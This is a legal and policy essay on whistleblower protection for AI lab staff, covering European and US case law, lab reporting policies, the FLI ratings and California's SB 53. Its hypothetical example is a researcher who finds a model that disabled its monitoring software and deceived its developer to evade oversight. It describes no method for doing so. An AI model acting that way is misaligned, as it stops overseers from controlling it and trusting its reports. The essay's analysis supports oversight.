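*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) applied these criteria to a company. Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse in Berlin, had repeatedly told her employer that it had too few staff to care for its residents. She then filed a criminal complaint accusing it of fraud for knowingly failing to provide the standard of care it advertised. Prosecutors dropped the case. The company fired her without notice after a leaflet about the complaint circulated, and a German appeal court upheld the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Germany had violated Article 10. It accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in its reputation and commercial success, but gave more weight to the public interest in the care of vulnerable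 old people.

The state of Berlin owned most of that company, which weakens *Heinisch* as support for covering private labs. *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) involved a fully private employer, the accounting firm PwC. Its employee Raphaël Halet gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. The tax arrangements were lawful, and Halet had a duty of professional secrecy. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber, which hears the Strasbourg court's most important cases, held by 12 votes to 5 that the fine violated Article 10, because the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to PwC and its clients.

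*Halet* concerned a criminal penalty imposed by the state, so it does not settle when a private company may dismiss someone. But the court had already accepted in *Palomo Sánchez v. Spain* (2011) that Article 10 covers dismissals by private companies. The workers in that case lost because they had published a crude cartoon attacking colleagues and a manager. These cases establish that private employees can rely on Article 10, but they give little guidance on how much protection a private lab's staff would receive.

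The authenticity criterion could be particularly hard for AI researchers to meet. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital doctor reported his superior to prosecutors on suspicion of killing patients. He had looked only at the electronic records, and the paper files would have shown that his suspicion was unfounded. The hospital dismissed him, and the court found no violation because, although he had acted in good faith, he had not checked carefully enough. A researcher who warns about what a model will do after release cannot authenticate that prediction the way she could a test log, so she would probably have to show that she had checked the evidence behind it.

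Article 10 doesn't protect an employee in California, but it matters to labs with European staff, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London. British courts must interpret legislation, including the British whistleblower statute, consistently with Article 10 where they can. Applying to the Strasbourg court is a last resort, and it is slow. Heinisch won there more than six years after her dismissal, and the court could award her money but could not reinstate her.

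### Labs are not state actors

Public-employee speech rules would protect an American lab employee without a new statute if a court treated her employer as part of the government. Government funding and regulation are rarely enough for that. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school for students with behavioural problems had dismissed staff who clashed with its director. The school received at least 90% of its budget from public funds and was extensively regulated. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that the dismissals were not state action, because the government had not compelled or even influenced them. A lab that earns part of its revenue from the Pentagon is much further from being a state actor than that school was.

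The result might differ if an official pressured a lab into dismissing a critic, but a safety researcher could still lose. Norcott discusses a Virginia case in which the public relations director of a private tourism organisation emailed state officials to criticise a welcome centre. The director claimed that a state official had forced his dismissal. The federal court accepted that this would be state action, but he lost because the emails were duty speech, meaning that he sent them as part of his job.

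If the government took over an AI lab, the lab's staff might gain First Amendment rights against their employer. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by special law to serve public purposes and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A minority shareholding or a large contract would not meet that standard.

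An employee might also argue that a court acts for the government when it enforces her confidentiality agreement. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), where two newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then named him, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that enforcing the promise was state action. But it held that the First Amendment did not excuse the newspapers, partly because they had chosen to restrict themselves. A lab would argue that an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement made the same choice.

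The state action rule is an obstacle in court, but it is a weak argument against a statute, because legislatures often impose on private employers duties that resemble the government's constitutional ones. The Constitution forbids public agencies to discriminate by race, for example, and Congress forbade private employers to do so in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Connecticut likewise removed the state action requirement for employees' speech by statute.

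### Safety warnings are usually duty speech

The duty-speech rule is the greater problem for a lab's safety staff. Their job is to find and report dangers, so a statute that copied federal public-employee law exactly would not protect their most important warnings, including the researcher's memo.

Connecticut protects duty speech (speech that is part of an employee's job) only because it departed from federal law. Many leading labs are in California, where an appeals court held in 2009 that the state's constitution protects no more duty speech than *Garcetti* does. The Connecticut Supreme Court found that ruling unpersuasive, even though California's free-speech clause is worded much like Connecticut's and also covers "all subjects." If California's legislature wanted to use public-employee rules to protect safety researchers, it would need to cover duty speech explicitly.

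Dianon objected that without *Garcetti* every health worker would become a "roving ombudsman free to overrule her employer". Labs could raise a similar objection, since a safety team may write many critical memos about a single model. But *Trusz* would protect an employee from punishment without giving her power over the decision, so a lab could reject her memo and continue the training run. Nothing in the ruling suggests that the lab would have to tolerate a refusal to work like Schumann's.

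A more serious difficulty is telling a threat to safety from a disagreement about policy. The researcher would say she had reported a threat, while her managers would say that everyone accepts the test result and she merely disagrees about what to do next. The Connecticut Supreme Court gives the example of a traffic official who wants an 80-mile-per-hour speed limit on interstate highways, against the state's policy. That is plainly a policy disagreement, but the example doesn't help much when specialists dispute a model's dangers.

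The court also stated that inaccurate duty speech would not be protected. If judges applied this rule strictly to predictions, an employee could lose her case because the harm she predicted never happened, perhaps because the lab acted on her warning. A statute for AI labs should instead require that the employee reasonably believed what she reported, as many whistleblower laws do.

### A lab's secrets and its own speech

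A lab has commercial interests that a public agency lacks, including profits, trade secrets and a lead over competitors. A leaked description of a training method could let a rival copy years of work. Some leaks could also endanger the public, for example by revealing how to get around a model's safeguards.

Courts can weigh these interests, as the Strasbourg court weighed PwC's. Public employers also keep secrets, and *Pickering* left room for treating jobs that require confidentiality differently. The strength of the secrecy objection also depends on the audience. An internal memo doesn't reveal trade secrets to competitors, so protecting those secrets is no reason to let a lab punish the memo's author.

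Under a balancing test, an employee has to speak before she knows how a judge will weigh the interests. Nobody has established how to weigh a warning about a possible catastrophe against the value of a trade secret. A cautious employee would assume that she might lose and say nothing to outsiders. A statute that names particular audiences and subjects protects fewer disclosures, but she can better predict whether it protects hers.

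Private employers have constitutional rights of their own, which government agencies do not have against their staff. EPI points out that companies can invoke the First Amendment when the government regulates their speech, and that courts may strike down laws meant to give workers more freedom. Norcott gave this as one reason for applying *Garcetti* to private companies. He thought courts would otherwise have to choose sides in viewpoint disputes between private parties.

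He cited a federal case about the actress Vanessa Redgrave, who sued the Boston Symphony Orchestra for cancelling her performance over her support for the Palestine Liberation Organization. The appeals court doubted that laws against private discrimination were a good model for protecting speech. In its view, free speech has traditionally meant freedom from government interference, which leaves private parties free to oppose each other.

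That is a reasonable concern when an orchestra decides whom to present on stage, because a performance is a form of expression. The concern is weaker when a lab dismisses a researcher over an internal memo, since the lab would not be telling the public anything by keeping her. It would be strongest if a statute made a lab keep a spokesperson who publicly contradicted its position. The court in *Trusz* left the issue for a future case because UBS Realty had not claimed that protecting Trusz's speech would violate the company's own First Amendment rights.

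### Staff of government AI institutes

Some people who test advanced AI models work for the government. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models from private labs. Its employees can invoke the First Amendment and the Whistleblower Protection Act against their employer. The duty-speech rule also applies to them, so if one tells her supervisor that a lab's model is dangerous, the First Amendment probably doesn't protect the report. The staff of Britain's AI Security Institute are civil servants, and Article 10 applies directly to their employer.

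Federal employees also have limited remedies. In *Bush v. Lucas* (1983), an engineer at a NASA space flight centre claimed that his superior had demoted him for criticising the centre in the media. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to let him sue for damages because Congress had created a system of civil service appeals. He had used those appeals to regain his position and receive back pay.

These protections do not cover employees of the labs whose models an institute tests. If the safety researcher told someone at the institute about her findings, she would still need a whistleblower statute to protect her from her own lab.

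### When the government retaliates against a lab

The First Amendment can protect a lab from the government, but this does not protect the lab's staff from the lab. The leading case is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr collected rubbish under contract for a county in Kansas and often criticised the county's governing board, which voted to end the arrangement. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing existing government contracts because of what they say. Courts use a version of the *Pickering* test that weighs the government's interests as a buyer of services. The Court did not decide whether companies bidding for new contracts have the same protection.

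A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised this issue in 2026. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts, in California and Washington, D.C.

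In March the California judge temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found evidence that it was punishing Anthropic for criticising its contracting position in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the forum post *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Defense Department records had mentioned the company's "hostile manner through the press". At a hearing that Lawfare covered, the government's lawyer agreed, in response to a hypothetical from the judge, that *Pickering* and *Umbehr* would apply if the government acted to stop unfair criticism of the president. That summer the judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism.

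In the Washington case, which involved a different statute, a federal appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the retaliation claim, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract terms, not for its public advocacy. PJ Media is a partisan opinion site, and its article contradicts itself about which judge wrote for the majority, so its account of the reasoning deserves some caution.

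*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) had already questioned the free-speech claim in March. *Umbehr* protects a contractor's criticism, but a customer can ordinarily refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic had both refused the Pentagon's terms and criticised it in public, so it is hard to establish which the government was responding to. But the designation went further than ending a contract, because it barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. That is harder to explain as an ordinary customer's choice, though the appeals court accepted a security reason for it.

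The litigation was still unresolved in November. Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request. Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

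The California ruling therefore illustrates the protection that *Umbehr* gives contractors, and the Washington ruling suggests how the government can get around it. Neither ruling concerns what Anthropic may do to its own staff. If the company had dismissed an engineer for publicly criticising its position on military contracts, he could not have used the First Amendment against it.

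## The case for raising concerns inside the company first

The safety researcher already used an internal channel when she sent her memo to her managers. People who favour internal reporting would tell her to take it higher, to a compliance officer or the board, before contacting anyone outside. Their main reason is that the people who can best judge her finding, and those who could stop the training run the same day, work at the lab.

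A colleague who maintains the monitoring software might see within minutes that an employee raising a concern had set it up wrongly, or that the problem was worse than the employee thought. An outsider would first need the logs, the test code and someone to explain them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends raising most safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". AIWI has pressed the labs hard over their policies, but it also expects most concerns to be raised internally first. In *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for labs to publish those policies, it explains that research and engineering depend on discussion, and that safety risks are often less clear-cut than bribery or accounting fraud.

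Discussion inside the company can also catch mistakes before they do much harm. A colleague might have told the hospital doctor in *Gawlik* to check the paper files before he accused his superior. A false alarm that stays inside a lab takes up a few hours of some people's time, but one that reaches a newspaper can harm people who did nothing wrong, and it makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

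Outside authorities may also lack the power to act. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the California office that receives reports of AI incidents has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. But a lab's managers can halt a training run even if no one has broken a law.

Finally, an internal report keeps trade secrets and dangerous details, such as exactly how the model disabled its monitor, among people who already have access to them.

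These are good reasons to raise concerns inside the company first. They don't justify a law requiring employees to do so, as some states have required of public employees, because a company could use the required steps to delay. The reasons also weaken once informed colleagues have examined the evidence and rejected the warning. The researcher's managers understood her memo, so a second internal report will help her only if it reaches someone who might judge it differently. Whether it does depends on the lab's policy.

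### What the labs' policies promise

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It covers former employees only where European Union law requires it. Contract workers should normally go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. People covered by the policy can raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. One example is a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

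An employee whose concern isn't resolved through normal discussion can take it to the Compliance team, either directly or through the Integrity Line, a reporting system that lets Compliance exchange messages with someone who remains anonymous. Compliance consults subject experts and may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the issue, or it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Because Compliance makes this decision, the board may never hear of the concern.

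OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and to provide an update within 30, and it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing some kinds of case. For safety concerns, it promises only to notify the employee when the review ends. Intentional breaches of safety policy count as misconduct, so an employee who reports one gets a firmer timetable than an employee who reports a new danger that breaks no rule.

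The promise against retaliation is broad enough to cover subtle punishments, such as isolating someone who raised a concern. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and an employee who receives a bad review after writing an unwelcome memo may find it hard to prove that the review was retaliation.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on testing its models and guarding against dangerous ones. AIWI stresses that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic dealt with other misconduct in policies it had not published. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the scaling policy. A researcher with a safety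 concern that didn't involve such a breach would apparently have to use the forum.

Tying protection to a company's own commitments is also weak because the company can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, criticises Anthropic for retreating, in the third version of its scaling policy, from its pledge to pause development. An employee who objected to training that the old version would have paused might no longer have a breach to report.

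Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). xAI had told the institute that it had a policy but kept it private, as the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records. For these three labs, the July 2026 index relied mostly on what the companies wrote in answer to a survey, plus Meta's public harassment policy. The institute scored each lab out of 10 on 29 points, including these:

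| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people covered, including former staff and contractors | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting breaches of safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Anonymous reporting with replies | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
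| Independent and expert investigators | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Specific list of forbidden retaliation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Right to appeal the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The Future of Life Institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so a zero can mean either that a safeguard doesn't exist or that the company hasn't disclosed it. Google's high marks also call for caution, because outsiders cannot read the policy they are based on. Google scored only 2 for making that policy accessible to the people it covers.

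### California's mandatory anonymous channel

California no longer leaves this entirely to the companies. SB 53 requires the largest labs to run an anonymous internal channel. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, it works as follows:

1. The duty falls on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.
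2. The company must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports by "covered employees", the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents.
3. The employee must believe in good faith that her information indicates a violation of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
4. Every month, the company must tell her how its investigation stands and what it has done in response.
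5. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
6. If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not apply to that person.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

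In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information. Others have probably qualified since, as models and revenues have grown.

The researcher in the example would very likely count as a covered employee if her lab is large enough. The law's list of critical safety incidents includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and she tests for such behaviour. It is less certain that her finding indicates a danger on the required scale. But she needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, so she can report before that question is settled.

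Anonymity may not protect her much. Her managers have already read her signed memo about the finding, so an anonymous report that repeated it would point to her. Even without the memo, she would be one of the few people who had seen the test results. The Institute for Law & AI expects companies to be able to identify many of the people who report anonymously, especially if only covered employees may use the channel. It also notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying.

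If the company identifies an employee who used SB 53's anonymous channel properly and punishes her for it, she could still have no claim under the law's separate rules against retaliation. The channel requires only good faith, but those rules require reasonable cause to believe the report, which is a stricter standard.

The exception for accused executives is also weaker than it looks, because it frees the company from having to send the report to the accused person but does not forbid the company to send it. The law does not name an independent person to investigate the chief executive either. The other directors must still receive the report, which is a safeguard if they are willing to question him.

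The law also does not define "reasonable", so a company might have the channel run by its own lawyers or by an executive who could be the subject of a complaint. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the requirement of a channel but objects that the law promises no confidentiality to employees who use it under their own names. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of California's whistleblower rules, a trivial sum for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

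OpenAI's policy links to SB 53 and offers an anonymous channel, but it doesn't spell out everything the law requires. AIWI found no commitment in it to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors or annual notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to trust the channel can't tell from the policy.

OpenAI's policy may go further than the law requires by letting all staff use the anonymous channel for safety concerns. SB 53 requires the channel only for covered employees. AIWI reads the broader access as a sign that OpenAI treats all staff as covered.

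### Evidence on internal reporting

In the best-known large study of internal reporting, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined reports that employees of ordinary US public companies had made through internal whistleblowing systems. Companies that received more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. This suggests that staff use a system when they trust it, and that many complaints are not necessarily a sign of a bad company.

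The study cannot prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits. Its findings are even harder to apply to AI labs, where safety concerns are often predictions, unlike typical internal complaints about harassment or false expenses. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether a lab handles dangerous models well, because people don't sue over a catastrophe before it happens.

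Figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays people whose information leads to successful enforcement, suggest that employees tend to raise concerns internally first anyway. According to *Call on AI Companies*, about three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem within their organisations. Supporters of internal reporting can cite this as evidence that whistleblowers are rarely disloyal, although the figure covers only people whose companies failed to fix the problem and who turned out to be right. It omits employees whose employers listened and those who gave up.

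AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If nearly all whistleblowers speak to a manager first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if reporting inside is no riskier than reporting outside. Still, internal reporters are punished often enough to produce many court cases.

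There is little evidence from the labs. AIWI has interviewed current and former employees and concludes that many don't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One told AIWI they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. AIWI doesn't state how many people it interviewed, and employees who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblower organisation.

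A larger survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University could help. It asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta which concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate what they raise. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results are publicly known.

The survey may show common fears among the people who responded, but its privacy protections mean it can't establish how many lab employees share those fears or which lab has the worst problem. Respondents choose to take part, may skip any question and need not name their employer. AIWI tries to screen out impostors through its recruitment methods, by checking for inconsistent answers and by asking questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It has also said it will not rank companies.

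The Future of Life Institute's ratings compare companies, but small differences in score mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous reporting with replies, although OpenAI promises this in its policy. The institute appears, from its figures, to give its five groups of measures equal weight. If so, changing that zero to a 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score by about a quarter of a point and nearly close the gap with Anthropic. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, although AIWI had found no such process in the policy.

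The scores have risen since the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), from 4.7 to 5.7 for Anthropic, 4.8 to 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.9 to 5.6 for Google and 2.2 to 4.7 for Meta. xAI's score stayed at 1.0. Some of the increase comes from better disclosure. Anthropic's accessibility score, for example, went from 0 to 10 after it published its policy. This helps staff who want to read the policy, but it doesn't mean that anyone investigates their concerns better.

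A company can also have a good written policy and still be hostile to critics. While Meta's score more than doubled, the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting her memoir, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute records such cases separately from its scores for policy quality. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so it could not consider OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October. The reasons for the dismissals are disputed.

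### When the company judges its own case

The main objection to internal reporting is that the company judges the complaint and stands to lose if it is right. Stopping a training run wastes expensive computing time and may let a competitor release its model first. Reviewers may also own equity whose value depends on the release. These incentives can lead even honest reviewers to find reasons why the risk is acceptable.

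The conflict of interest is clearest when company lawyers handle the reports. The National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, warns that these lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower", and need not pass complaints to the government. The Center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels. Before OpenAI revised its policy in 2026, its legal team was heavily involved in handling reports, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the same conflict. OpenAI has since given Compliance the central role, but doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives.

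One answer from supporters of internal channels is to send serious concerns to independent directors, who don't run the company day to day and can overrule the people who do. SB 53's quarterly reports are a step in this direction. But three months is a long time during a training run, and directors who see only the company's summary of a technical dispute may not realise anything is wrong. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, yet AIWI found no way for an employee to appeal to it directly when she disagrees with the outcome. Adding a direct appeal would be simple, and it would give the researcher in the example somewhere to go after her managers rejected her memo.

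An outside ombudsperson, who receives complaints independently of management, could be better at protecting an employee's identity. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta full marks on this point because an outside provider operates a reporting channel for them. That is a low standard, because a provider can keep a name secret without having any influence over the company's decision. At OpenAI, for example, the company's own Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and reviews the reports. A real ombudsperson for AI safety would need access to the test results, experts to interpret them and a right to address the board.

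The employees who signed the June 2024 open letter on the right to warn asked for a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with suitable expertise. No lab is known to have accepted all of that. AIWI offers a modest substitute called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. It may help an employee find out whether her worry is reasonable, but the experts can't examine the model.

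The company also has its own reasons to listen. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and that executives fear losing staff who decide their employer is behaving badly. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so an objection shared by a whole team can influence the company even if no law supports it. This pressure works only when colleagues know about the concern, so an anonymous report that stays with Compliance doesn't create it.

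When a company publishes its reporting policy, outsiders can find faults in it. OpenAI's first published policy, from October 2024, was three pages long. AIWI and a group of whistleblowing specialists reviewed it and sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI wholly or partly adopted eight of them in its 13-page version of January 2026, but it told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the review, so the review may not have prompted all of these changes. Companies have little reason to keep their policies secret, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. Companies such as ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Tata Steel publish theirs.

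A published policy doesn't show what happens to the people who use it, so *Call on AI Companies* also asks labs to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many reporters complain of retaliation. Every company in the institute's 2026 index scored zero for measuring these things. A lab could publish each year how many safety concerns reached its board and how many changed a decision, without disclosing what the concerns were.

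## The case for reporting to government

When managers have rejected a warning and the board may never see it, an employee can still report it outside the company without making it public. Supporters of reporting to government recommend going to a public authority, such as California's attorney general, because it is independent of the lab, can compel evidence and can keep information confidential.

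Independence matters because labs, unlike an attorney general, are under heavy financial pressure to keep going. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Almost $70 billion of that was due within a year, roughly equal to a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Commitments this large give executives a strong reason to believe that a training run can safely continue.

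An authority can also demand documents that a lab doesn't want to hand over. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, over OpenAI's safeguards and the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). This power works much better with an insider's help, because officials can't ask for a test result they have never heard of. If the researcher tells them the date of her memo and who received it, they can order the lab to produce the memo, and she may not need to take any documents herself.

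Telling an official also exposes less than telling a journalist. California exempts the reports that covered employees make under SB 53 from its Public Records Act, so a rival lab can't get them with a records request. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Officials sometimes leak, and hackers sometimes break into government systems, but the need to protect a lab's secrets is a much weaker objection to reporting to government than to press disclosure.

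### Statutes reverse the constitutional order

American legislators have largely accepted this reasoning. Statutes protecting private-sector whistleblowers usually cover reports to superiors and officials but not to the press. Courts have done roughly the reverse under the First Amendment, protecting Pickering's letter to a newspaper but not Ceballos's memo to his supervisors.

These are the main laws that could protect a lab employee from retaliation:

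| Law | What she may report | To a superior | To a public authority | To the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Yes | The attorney general or a "federal authority" | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A suspected violation of law | Yes | Any government or law enforcement agency | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Suspected fraud on shareholders and related offences | Yes | A federal agency or Congress | No |
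| Dodd-Frank Act | A suspected violation of securities law | Only if she has also reported to the SEC | The SEC | No |
| Federal contractor statutes | Danger to the public, or misconduct involving a federal contract | Only one responsible for dealing with misconduct | Congress, inspectors general and several others | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | A violation of law, or danger to the public | Yes | Any public body | No |

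Courts take these lists of recipients literally. Boeing fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, after they told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as failings in the company's financial controls. They argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act should protect them because a news story might alert Congress or a regulator to the problem. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, rejected the argument because the media are not among the recipients the Act names.

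### SB 53's rules against retaliation

SB 53 requires only large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but its rules against retaliation apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. They protect "covered employees", meaning staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the term to include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can count as such an incident. A stricter court might include only the team that handles catastrophic risks.

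The researcher should qualify on either reading. Her safety job entitles her to protection under SB 53, although under *Garcetti* the same job would deprive her memo of constitutional protection. An engineer on an unrelated team who noticed the same behaviour would keep constitutional protection under *Garcetti* but would not qualify under SB 53.

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the transparency rules in the same law. In either case, she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

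California's AI safety law lets covered employees report a danger before it causes harm, although San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law mostly protects employees only once harm has happened. Most of the law's "critical safety incidents" do require actual harm, but that term determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

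The article's complaint about the threshold is stronger. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, told the paper that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk might cause. Reasonable cause is a lower standard than proof, but the researcher would still have to connect her test result to a single incident on the scale that the law requires. A fall in the value of the lab's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion damage threshold. The law also doesn't count a cyberattack that a model carries out on a person's instructions, however large, unless the danger fits another category, such as expert help with a weapon. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity too, so an employee worried about a military use of her lab's model may have no protection for reporting it.

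The other ground, a breach of the transparency rules, may be easier for her. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the company handles risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Suppose her lab's framework promises to restrict any model that can disable its monitoring software, and her managers leave such a model unrestricted. They might have broken the law, and she could report that without estimating how many people might die. A vaguer framework would help her less, and the lab decides how specific to be.

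Under AGORA's copy of the text, a covered employee has protection when she reports to:

- the California attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law also doesn't list the state's Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, even though labs must send their own incident reports there. Outside evaluators aren't listed as recipients, and the law doesn't protect them if they report. Ganz and Koch say in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators cut this protection at the last minute. A confidentiality agreement with the lab can therefore prevent an evaluator who finds a danger from disclosing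 it.

For covered employees, by contrast, SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents these reports. The confidentiality agreement that the researcher signed can't stop her from going to the attorney general. But the law would not stop a lab from forbidding her to criticise the company in the press. The San Francisco Public Press objects that the law doesn't mention equity, which OpenAI threatened to take away in its exit agreements. A court would presumably treat it as retaliation if a lab cancelled someone's shares because of a protected report, but legislators could easily have spelled this out.

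An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may order the lab to pay her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the lab has to justify the punishment. She can also ask for a temporary order early in the case. The judge may grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. A temporary order could matter more than the final judgment, since a lawsuit may last years and a training run lasts months. The lab can still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

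### Who lost protection in the final bill

Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors and board members. Amendments in early September 2025 removed them and limited protection to safety staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, later said he could not remember the details of the late amendments.

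Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more people would use them unfairly, and that labs had a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets.

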